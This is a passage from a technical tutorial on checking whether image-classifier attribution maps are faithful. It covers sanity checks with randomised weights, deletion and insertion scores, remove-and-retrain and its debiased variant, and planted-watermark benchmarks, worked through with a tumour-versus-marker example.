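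### Logits can change while the probabilities stay the same

A classifier's probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

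The gradient of logit $i$, however, changes from $\nabla f_i$ to $\nabla f_i + \nabla g$. Suppose the scan classifier's logits are $2t$ for "tumour" and 0 for "healthy", where $t$ is the visibility of the tumour, and we add $5m$ to both, where $m$ is the visibility of the marker. The probability still depends only on the tumour, but the "tumour" logit is now $2t + 5m$, so its gradient is larger for the marker than for the tumour. Occlusion has the same problem if it tracks this logit, because removing the marker lowers the logit by 5.

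*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. After an alteration that left the probabilities unchanged, heat maps computed from the logits highlighted the upper left corner regardless of the class, while those computed from the probabilities stayed the same.

The problem can also arise without tampering, because the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities and so does not constrain $g$. To explain why logit gradients still look so orderly in ordinary networks, Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also act as a rough model of the data, in which the gradient of a class's logit shows what would make the image more typical of that class. In their experiments, making this implicit model more accurate improved the gradient maps, and making it less accurate worsened them.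 On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the network with the improved maps was less accurate at classification, at 72.2 per cent instead of 78.0. A clear logit map may therefore show what films with tumours generally look like, including ribs that appear just as clearly on healthy films.

With two classes, the engineer can avoid the problem by explaining the log-odds, because $g$ cancels when she subtracts one logit from the other. With more classes, she can subtract the logit of a particular alternative class. Explaining the probability also removes $g$, but it brings back saturation. For two classes, the gradient of the probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the gradient of the log-odds, so at $p = 0.99$ it is about a hundred times smaller.

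Switching from logits to probabilities helps only some attribution methods. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), methods that integrate gradients did better with logits, while Grad-CAM and its relatives did better with probabilities. (Grad-CAM makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, weighting each of that layer's feature maps by its average gradient.) Results for plain gradient methods varied.

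### Backward rules that redraw the image

Most convolutional networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. When the software computes a gradient, it goes back through the network and blocks the signal at every unit whose input was negative. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation change this rule to produce cleaner pictures. DeconvNet blocks negative gradients instead, and guided backpropagation blocks both:

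| Input to the unit | Gradient from the layer above | Plain gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation produces cleaner pictures partly because it roughly copies the input. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that, in a simple convolutional network with many random filters, the method approximately returns the original image, whichever class it is supposed to explain.

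A patch of two pixels with the values $(1, 0)$ shows why. Suppose the network has many copies of the filters $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Only copies of $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ respond to the patch. Random weights, about half of them negative, connect these copies to the "tumour" logit. The plain gradient sums the filters with weights of both signs, which mostly cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive weights, so it adds roughly equal amounts of $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. The sum points in the direction $(1,0)$, which is the patch itself. Different random weights connect the filters to the "healthy" logit, but guided backpropagation gives the same result.

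DeconvNet produces noise in this simple network, but it behaves much like guided backpropagation once the network has max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. The proof assumes random weights, but Nie and colleagues also tested a trained VGG-16 on a picture of a cat. When they chose a different class to explain, the guided backpropagation and DeconvNet maps barely changed, while the plain gradient changed a lot.

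Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a different cause of the same fault in several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the score for a class and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats this down to the pixels. One common version gives credit only to units that contributed positively. Each layer then multiplies the scores by a matrix without negative entries, for example

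$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the starting scores are $(1, 0)$ for "tumour" and $(0, 1)$ for "healthy", one such layer turns them into $(0.70, 0.30)$ and $(0.40, 0.60)$. After four layers, they are about $(0.575, 0.425)$ and $(0.567, 0.433)$, so the two classes have nearly the same map. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, which gives the same map for any starting scores, up to a scale factor. On VGG-16, this version of LRP produced almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture.

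DeepLIFT was the only method with altered backward rules that passed Sixt and colleagues' tests. It compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input, and its positive and negative scores can influence each other. When they removed this interaction, DeepLIFT failed too, which supports their explanation. The explanation doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which applies an extra ReLU on the backward pass and so does more than multiply matrices. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a theory that covers both kinds of method.

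### Multiplying by the input

Some tools multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, which favours bright pixels. A bright pixel with a value of 1 and a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.1. A dark pixel with a value of 0.05 and a gradient of 1 scores 0.05, even though the model is ten times as sensitive to it.

The scores also depend on how the software stores brightness, just as the attribution of gender depended on how its column was coded. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that give identical outputs for handwritten digits, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Gradient × input gave different maps for the two networks, and so did Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. Plain gradients gave the same map for both, as did Integrated Gradients when the baseline was black in both codings.

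### The randomisation test

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that can detect some of these faults. If a map describes what the model has learned, it should change when the researcher destroys the learned weights. The procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random values.
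3. Compute the map again for the same image and class.
4. Measure how similar the two maps are.
5. Randomise the next layer down as well, and repeat until the whole network is random.

They measured the similarity between two maps in four ways. The first two use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how the maps rank the pixels, once with the signed attributions and once with their absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. The fourth compares the directions of the edges.

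The table combines their results with those of Sixt and colleagues.

| Method | When the weights became random | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, Grad-CAM | The map changed | Adebayo and colleagues |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | The map hardly changed | Adebayo and colleagues |
| Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients | The signs changed but the object stayed visible | Adebayo and colleagues |
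| LRP with positive contributions only, PatternAttribution, RectGrad, DeconvNet | The map hardly depended on the later layers | Sixt and colleagues |
| DeepLIFT | The map changed | Sixt and colleagues |

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports similar results. Randomizing the model's weights changed the maps from DeepLIFT and from methods that leave the gradient unmodified.

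The mixed result for gradient × input and Integrated Gradients comes from multiplying by the input. Suppose four pixels have attributions of 1, −0.8, 0.1 and −0.05, and randomisation flips the signs of the first and last, giving −1, −0.8, 0.1 and 0.05. The rank correlation between the signed maps is −0.2, but between the absolute values it is 1. In Adebayo and colleagues' tests on Inception v3, an ImageNet network, the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, but the outline of a bird remained visible much longer. An engineer who looks only at a heat map of absolute values could easily miss the change.

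"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also describes a test on networks trained with randomly shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images, but it learns no real connection between images and labels. The input digit was still visible in maps made with gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, and an analyst could have mistaken these maps for explanations of a working model.

Part of what remains visible comes from the network's design. In a convolutional layer with small filters, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. The same units are active throughout a uniform area, so the gradient is uniform there, but it changes at an edge because different units become active. Even an untrained network's gradient map can therefore show outlines. Adebayo and colleagues showed that an ordinary edge detector, which involves no model, produces pictures much like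 some saliency maps.

### Objections to the test

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the result depends on the task. An image from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, contains only the digit. A trained network's map should highlight the digit, and a random network's map may do the same because there is nothing else to highlight. So if the two maps agree, that doesn't show that the method is at fault.

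They designed tasks in which the correct map is known and should differ from a random network's map. In one, they paired photographs from two groups of ImageNet classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation each highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one. Guided backpropagation therefore passed this test, although it had failed the original one.

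This shows that guided backpropagation does more than copy the image, but doubts about the method remain. Yona and Greenfeld compared a trained network with an entirely random one, so differences in the lower layers could account for the result. Sixt and colleagues found that guided backpropagation maps stayed the same when they randomised only the last layer. That layer separates "tumour" from "healthy", so the engineer still has reason to avoid the method.

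*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) describes another difficulty, which comes from the order in which the layers are randomised. Starting from the top leaves the lower layers intact, and their strongest signals are likely to dominate the output even after the top weights become random. Suppose a unit that responds to the marker has an activity of 10 and another unit has an activity of 0.1. With random top weights of −0.7 and 0.9, they contribute −7 and 0.09 to the output. The marker still affects the output most, so an accurate map should still highlight it. A map that changes little after the first few steps may therefore be correct.

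The result can also depend on the similarity measure. A tool that produced pure noise would do very well on rank correlation, because two unrelated noise maps have a rank correlation near zero. Measures can disagree about real methods too. Adebayo and colleagues reported that Grad-CAM passed, but on Inception v3 its SSIM scores were about as high as those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which failed. Ranking methods by how much their maps change would therefore be a mistake.

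### A statistical test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the idea from saliency maps to other ways of explaining a model. The title refers to a 2009 study that showed a dead salmon photographs of people in an MRI scanner. The analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had not corrected for the large number of tests. The paper proposes checking interpretability methods by running the complete analysis on networks that have learned nothing.

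The user chooses a statistic $T$ that measures how good an explanation is, calculates it for the trained network, then repeats the whole analysis on $B$ randomised networks. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B + 1},$$

where $\#$ counts the random networks that do at least as well as the trained one. With 20 random networks the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

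Suppose the engineer's map puts 30 per cent of its attribution on the tumour, which covers 5 per cent of the film. That is six times what an even spread would put there. If the maps from 3 of 20 random networks put at least as much on the tumour, perhaps because tumours are bright and the tool favours bright pixels, the p-value is 4/21, or 0.19. She then has little evidence that her map reflects anything the classifier learned.

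The paper's own experiments had a similar result, although they tested probes, not saliency maps. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from a network's internal activity. Probes trained on any layer of the language model BERT could tell positive movie reviews from negative ones with accuracy well above chance. But no layer gave significantly higher accuracy than the same layer in 100 randomised copies of BERT. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers gave higher accuracy than the randomised copies. The words themselves carry much of the information needed for both tasks, and it is still present after passing through random layers.

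For attribution methods, the paper suggests using the correlation between the scores and the actual effects of changing the features as the test statistic. A perfect method would fail this test because it would describe a random network as accurately as a trained one. The correlation would be 1 for every network, so the p-value would also be 1. Overlap with the tumour avoids this problem because training should improve it, but it only tests whether the map shows learning about tumours. If the classifier relied entirely on the marker, even a perfect map would fail.

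The paper also claims that no dead salmons can remain after full randomisation, but up to one random network in twenty will still pass its test at a threshold of 0.05. An engineer who tests 100 films separately should therefore expect up to five false alarms.

Besides full randomisation, the paper proposes randomising a single block of layers, shuffling the labels or using a partly trained network. Each comparison tests something different. The paper also asks researchers to define what they want to explain, report how well the explanation fits and how much it varies, and check whether other explanations fit equally well. If several do, they should report all of them.

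### What passing the test proves

A gradient map that changes when the network's weights are randomised depends on those weights, but it may still be wrong. Suppose a programming error shifts every gradient map 50 pixels to the left. Randomising the weights changes the shifted map as much as it would change the correct one, so the shifted map passes the test even though it highlights the wrong part of the image.

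For her own classifier, the engineer can run the test on a few dozen films, using the log-odds as the output and comparing both signed and absolute values. She should randomise the last layer alone as well as the whole network. It also helps to compare the map with the output of an edge detector, since the marker may stand out because of its sharp edges.

If the marker is as bright in maps from fully random networks as in the trained classifier's map, its brightness is not evidence that the classifier learned to use it. If the marker is dimmer in the random networks' maps, the trained weights contributed to its brightness. She can then test the classifier directly by adding the marker to healthy films and seeing whether the log-odds rise.

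## Scoring explanations without favouring one tool

Several tools can pass the randomisation test and still give the engineer different maps. To choose between tools, researchers usually compare faithfulness scores. For most of these scores, they remove features in the order the attribution ranks them and record how the output changes. The removed features must be filled with other values, so a score can have the same problems as a tool that removes features.

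### Deletion and insertion curves

Deletion starts with the complete image and fills the highest-ranked feature, then the two highest, and so on until the whole image is filled. Insertion starts with a completely filled image and restores the features in the same order. Let $T_i$ be the set of the $i$ highest-ranked features, $D$ the set of all $d$ features, and $x_S$ the image in which only the features in $S$ are present. The two scores are

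$$\text{Deletion} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f(x_{D \setminus T_i}), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f(x_{T_i}).$$

A good ranking makes the output fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion, so it has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. The table shows both tests applied to the imaginary classifier from the first section, which outputs 0.9 if either the marker or the tumour is present and 0.1 if neither is. The film has three patches, and the fill is neutral.

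| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Deletion | Outputs during insertion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker, tumour, corner | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Tumour, marker, corner | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Corner, marker, tumour | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 1.9 |

Both scores are better, as they should be, for the rankings that put the empty corner last. The individual steps are harder to interpret. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) points out that when either of two features is enough to produce the output, whichever one the test removes first looks useless, because the output does not change.

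Some papers call deletion "most relevant first" and also test the opposite order, "least relevant first". Removing the least relevant features first produces the same images as insertion, in reverse order.

### Why the fill can decide the winner

Picard and colleagues measured how much information different fills remove, and also studied how the fill affects these scores. Even in a linear model with two features, the fill can change which feature ranks as more important. Let $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ and $x = (0.1, 2)$, so the output is 2.3. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 0.3, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 2.0. Adding random noise between 0 and 1, which averages 0.5, changes the output by an average of 1.5 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$. Judged by the size of the change, $x_2$ is more important with zeros and $x_1$ with noise.

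The result of each fill therefore matches a different tool. Gradient × input gives (0.3, 2.0), which matches the zero fill, while the plain gradient gives (3, 1), which matches the noise fill. Picard and colleagues prove that on linear models with a zero fill, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE (which averages the output over random masks) get the best possible deletion score. For added noise, they state that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image) get the best score.

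The statement about noise has a sign error. Noise with a positive average raises the output when the weights are positive, but a lower output counts as a better result under deletion. The table gives the average deletion score for both orders of removal.

| Order of removal | Set to zero | Add the noise | Subtract the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 2.0 + 0 = 2.0 | 3.8 + 4.3 = 8.1 | 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 |
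| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 0.3 + 0 = 0.3 | 2.8 + 4.3 = 7.1 | 1.8 + 0.3 = 2.1 |

With added noise, the plain gradient's order ($x_1$ first) gets the worse score. It gets the better score if the noise lowers the output, as in the last column, or if the test measures only the size of the change. Even with this correction, the best ranking depends on how the test alters the features.

The same calculation works for any constant fill $c$. Replacing $x_i$ with $c_i$ lowers a linear model's output by $w_i(x_i - c_i)$, and the deletion score is lowest when the features with the largest of these values are removed first. Integrated Gradients with baseline $c$ and occlusion with fill $c$ both give exactly these values. So if the engineer tests Integrated Gradients with a black baseline by blacking out pixels, no other method can beat it on a linear model. If she used a grey fill, a grey baseline would score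 best. The evaluation is circular because the tool and the test both rely on the assumption she wants to check.

Some recent methods make the evaluation more circular by searching directly for the highest score. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides an image into regions and looks for a small set that keeps the model's output high when a baseline image replaces the rest. That output is a point on the insertion curve. The paper compares its method with others by insertion and deletion and reports the best results so far. The method is useful to someone who wants a small part of the image that preserves the prediction under that fill, but its high insertion score mostly confirms that the search worked. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of the attribution method GreedyAS,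 which optimises a score that its developers introduced alongside it.

### Rankings on real networks

Picard and colleagues tested whether the fill used to replace deleted pixels matters in a deep network. They calculated deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods, using a ResNet-50 and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the fill, so a researcher could look for a fill that favours their preferred method.

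Insertion looked more reliable because its rankings changed much less across 11 fills and 14,000 explanations. Picard and colleagues then measured how far each partly filled image was from the training data, and found that 80 per cent of insertion's score comes from out-of-distribution images. Every insertion curve starts from an image made entirely of fill, so a method scores well if the first few patches it restores make the image resemble the training data. The same methods may be good at this whatever the fill, which would keep the rankings stable even if they don't measure faithfulness.

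Eighty per cent of the deletion score came from images close to the training data, but this is only limited reassurance. The later steps of a deletion curve add little to the score because the output has already dropped, and the fill may have caused that drop. The top-k test on ResNet-50 described earlier had this problem, since even a random ranking changed the predictions about as fast as the network's own LIME ranking.

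On a vision transformer, tested with nine fills and 6,000 explanations, deletion was as unstable as on ResNet-50, and insertion was less stable. The choice of fill therefore still mattered, despite the transformer's tolerance for missing patches.

### Retraining the network after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduces a test called remove-and-retrain (ROAR). ROAR uses the attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, then replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, so that such images are not unfamiliar to it. If the method found the important pixels, the new network should be inaccurate.

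Retraining greatly changes the result. A ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.68 per cent on complete ImageNet photographs. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, but a retrained one reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels still contained enough information to classify most of the images, so most of the original network's drop in accuracy came from its inability to handle images altered in this way.

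On ROAR, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, all popular tools, did worse than a random ranking of the pixels and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad did not beat the random ranking either. Two variants did much better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

ROAR tests a different network from the one that produced the maps, so these results do not prove that gradient maps are worse than random. Suppose the engineer's classifier uses only the marker, and every tumour film has a marker. A correct map highlights the marker. ROAR removes it from all the films and trains a new network, which learns to recognise the tumour instead. Accuracy stays high, and the correct map gets a bad score. Zhou and colleagues raise this objection. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that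 accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone, and they suggest testing several removal levels and looking for a sudden drop. This would help only if the map ranked the tumour high enough for the test to remove it too.

An artificial example in the ROAR paper, meant to show the value of retraining, also shows that retraining changes what the test measures. Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, only four of them informative about the label, and fitted a linear model. They removed features, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. The original model's accuracy fell quickly, while a retrained model's accuracy stayed the same until they began removing the informative features. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly approved a bad ranking.

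But all 16 features share a source of noise, and a least-squares model uses the 12 uninformative ones to cancel it. These 12 are suppressors, features unrelated to the label that a good model still uses. Removing them damages the original model, so the test without retraining correctly showed what that model used, which is what the engineer needs to know. ROAR correctly identified which features contain information about the label, which a developer needs to know when choosing which measurements to collect.

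ROAR also requires a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets to test 18 attribution methods and trained five networks on each dataset. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five removal levels, with three training runs for each combination, or 120 runs in total. That was too many for ImageNet, so the comparison used CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller.

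### How the shape of the mask gives away the class

Retraining introduces another problem, because the new network can learn to recognise the filled-in areas. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a task in which the network decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A correct map highlights the object, so ROAR fills it in, but the retrained network can still tell the side from the position of the filled-in area. Its accuracy stays perfect, so the correct map gets the worst possible score.

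They express this in terms of mutual information, written $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after filling. Then

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x').$$

The left side determines how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the mask. The third is the class information the mask would add beyond what the filled image already contains, and it is zero if the mask is plainly visible there.

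In the left-or-right task, the remaining pixels contain no information about the class, and the mask contains one bit, which is enough to choose between two equally likely answers. A conspicuous fill gives $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$ bit, so the network can always be right. A fill that hid the mask completely would give $0 + 1 - 1 = 0$ bits, and the network could only guess.

The leak is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, with no pixel values. It reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the complete images. The leak may help explain why gradient maps did worse than random in ROAR. A mask from a gradient map may outline the object and help the retrained network, whereas a random mask contains no information about the class.

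### Hiding the mask with interpolation

Rong and colleagues reduce the leak with a fill called noisy linear imputation. It assumes that each missing pixel is a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac16 \sum_{\text{direct}} x + \tfrac1{12} \sum_{\text{diagonal}} x.$$

The four direct neighbours each get a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If the direct neighbours have the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6, the missing pixel becomes $1.6/6 + 1.6/12 = 0.4$. When several adjacent pixels are missing, their equations depend on one another, so the software solves them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot recognise filled pixels by their smoothness. A second network trained to spot the filled pixels made almost no mistakes when the fill was constant, but many more with this method.

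Researchers tested eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 and compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Rankings compared | Constant fill | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
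| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a constant value, the order of removal could reverse a method's ranking. Among the Integrated Gradients variants, the one averaged over noisy copies of the input ranked worst when the test removed the most relevant pixels first and best when it removed the least relevant first. When the pixels were filled by interpolation, it ranked best under both orders.

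Retraining now made little difference to the rankings, so Rong and colleagues left it out and called the resulting test remove-and-debias (ROAD). Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR on the same hardware. ROAD also tests the original network, which avoids the risk that a retrained network will use the tumour instead of the marker.

Agreement between the rankings is good evidence that interpolation removes a source of inconsistency. The rankings could still be wrong, because two versions of a test can share a fault. One likely fault is that the score depends on the shape of the removed regions. Interpolation can restore most of the image from neighbouring pixels when a map selects scattered pixels, but it can't recover the content in the middle of a solid block. A smoother map may therefore score better even if it is no more accurate.

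*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) supports this concern. It blurred existing attribution maps or applied max-pooling, which replaces each value with the largest one nearby. Neither step uses the model, so neither can add information about what the model does. Yet the processed maps got better ROAD scores in most comparisons. ROAR had the same weakness. An engineer comparing a coarse Grad-CAM map with a detailed gradient map should therefore blur the detailed one to a similar coarseness first, or she may only be measuring smoothness.

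*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that ROAD is also limited to images, because its interpolation relies on neighbouring pixels having similar values. In a table of patient data, a missing blood pressure reading can't be interpolated from the columns next to it.

### Subtracting one curve from the other

*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) combines the two orders of removal in a single score, the symmetric relevance gain. The score is the area under the curve for removing the least important features first, minus the area for removing the most important first. In the terms used above, it is insertion minus deletion.

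Subtraction helps when the fill affects both curves equally. Suppose half the film is filled, and a neutral fill would give a score of 0.8 when the important half remains and 0.3 when it is filled. If black squares lower both scores by 0.2, they become 0.6 and 0.1, and the difference is still 0.5. A random ranking should score about zero on average, since its most and least important halves are interchangeable, which makes the combined score easier to interpret than either curve alone.

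The fill's effects cancel only if they depend on how much of the image is missing, not on which parts. That is doubtful for a convolutional network, whose output also depends on the shape of the hole. Removing the most important patches often leaves a single hole, while removing the least important ones leaves the important region surrounded by fill.

Picard and colleagues tested the combined score with ten fills and 12 attribution methods and found it as unstable as deletion and insertion. They suggest that it looked stable in the original experiments because those included no fills that remove a lot of information. The combined score can reduce one kind of bias, but a user still has to recompute it with different fills.

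Conclusions from a single fill are therefore fragile. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method for Image Explanations* (2024) bases the claim in its title on this score, calculated for three ImageNet networks with each image's average colour as the fill. The claim may be correct, but blurring a map can improve its ROAR and ROAD results without using the model, so some of the measured benefit of smoothing could be an artefact of the score.

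### Testing tools on models with a known answer

Another approach avoids scoring by removal and plants a feature that the model must use. Zhou and colleagues did this with bird photographs from pairs of species that networks easily confuse. They kept each image's label with probability $r$ and switched it otherwise, then altered the images according to their new labels, for example by adding a watermark to one class. A model that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. At $r = 0.5$ the label is independent of the species, so a model that is right 95 per cent of the time must be using the watermark.

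Switching the labels makes the answer known. Adding a feature that predicts the label is not enough, because the model may ignore it. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compared pairs of models and inputs in which the relative importance of features was supposed to be known, and reported that some tools tend to highlight unimportant features. But Zhou and colleagues argue that when the background perfectly predicts the label, a model can ignore the object in front of it, even if the object also predicts the label. A tool that assigns the object little importance may then be right.

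They trained 100 networks with five kinds of alteration: a watermark, blur, pixel noise, and changes in brightness and hue. For the 70 networks with more than 95 per cent accuracy, they calculated the share of the total attribution that fell inside the altered region, which should have been close to 100 per cent. None of the five tools, which included plain gradients, Grad-CAM and LIME, achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69 per cent when the region covered 40 per cent of the image. Evenly spread attribution would have put 40 per cent there.

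The tools often detected a watermark more easily than its absence. But a classifier that relies on the marker may label a film healthy because the corner is empty, so a map that leaves the empty corner dark does not show the engineer that the classifier ignored it. Zhou and colleagues therefore define the correct region as everywhere a watermark could appear, even on images without one.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses artificial images of birds from which researchers can cleanly remove individual parts, such as a beak or a wing. Removing a part produces a new picture of the bird, so no patch covers a gap. Researchers can then check whether the importance a tool assigns to each part matches the change in the model's output when that part is missing.

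These datasets can also test the scores themselves. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed geometric shapes on busy backgrounds unrelated to the class. They checked how closely several faithfulness scores tracked the overlap between each map and the shape, then repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds. Average Drop, a widely used score, did worst. It multiplies the image by the map and measures how much the model's confidence falls, so a map that highlights everything gets a perfect score. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels scored about as well as real explanations on Average Drop, but poorly on ROAD.

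They also propose their own score, ARCC, which combines ROAD with measures of how compact and how stable a map is. ARCC did best on the geometric shapes but only about as well as ROAD on FunnyBirds. Many of the shapes are small, which may favour a score that rewards compact maps.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to ordinary models. A network trained on a planted watermark relies on one strong, simple cue, while a hospital classifier may combine many weak ones. The known answer is also only approximate. A network might recognise a triangle by one corner, and a map of that corner would then be more accurate than a map of the whole shape. Even within Zhou and colleagues' experiments, a tool's performance depended on the kind of alteration, so success with a watermark did not guarantee success with a change in hue.

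They advise doing a "dry run" on data like the user's own. The engineer could assign random labels to some healthy films, add the marker to those labelled "tumour", and train a copy of her network on them. If LIME cannot find the marker in a network that uses nothing else, she has no reason to trust it when it does not highlight the marker in her real classifier. If LIME does find it, the tool has passed an easy test. She could make the test harder by using a fainter marker, or real tumour films with 80 per cent of the labels kept, so that the tumour is also informative.

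### What to report with a score

A faithfulness score is hard to judge without knowing how it changes with the fill, the score a random ranking gets under the same conditions, and how far the filled images are from the training data at each step.

The engineer could use black, the average colour and interpolation as her fills. At least one should differ from the fill or baseline that each tool uses, so that the test isn't circular. For deletion, comparing two tools and two controls on 200 films, with ten steps and three fills, takes 24,000 runs of the model, not counting the computation needed to make the maps. Making 24 LIME explanations with 1,000 masks each takes the same number of runs.

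One control should rank the patches at random. Removing random patches leaves scattered holes, which can disturb a network more than a single block, so this control may make the output fall quickly and hide a good tool's advantage. The other control should therefore use the tool's map for a different film, which has the typical shape of that tool's maps but the wrong content. If the right map does no better than the map for the other film, its score probably comes from its shape.

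For the distance from the training data, she can use the measure of realism from Picard and colleagues' comparison of fills. Dividing it by the typical distance for a complete film that was not in the training set gives a figure that is easy to read. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Share filled | Output, tool's map | Output, borrowed map | Output, random patches | Relative distance |
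|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 3.4 |

The tool's advantage at 10 per cent is convincing, because the filled films are still about as close to the training data as complete ones. At 50 per cent, all three outputs are low and the films are far from anything in training, so that row is weak evidence about the tool. A single area under the curve would mix the results from both steps. She should publish the results for each step separately, with a distance for each ranking if the distances differ much.

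If the tools' ranking changes with the fill, the evaluator should report the result for each fill separately. Averaging over three fills would produce a winner, but which tool won would depend on the fills she chose.

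## Dealing with runs and methods that disagree

The engineer now has two maps of the same film that disagree about the marker. A faithfulness score may not resolve the disagreement, because which map scores higher can depend on the value used to fill in removed pixels. She will learn more by looking for the cause of the disagreement, changing one thing at a time and starting with the test that takes the least effort.

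| What changed between the maps | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tool's random seed | Sampling noise | More samples, or report a tie |
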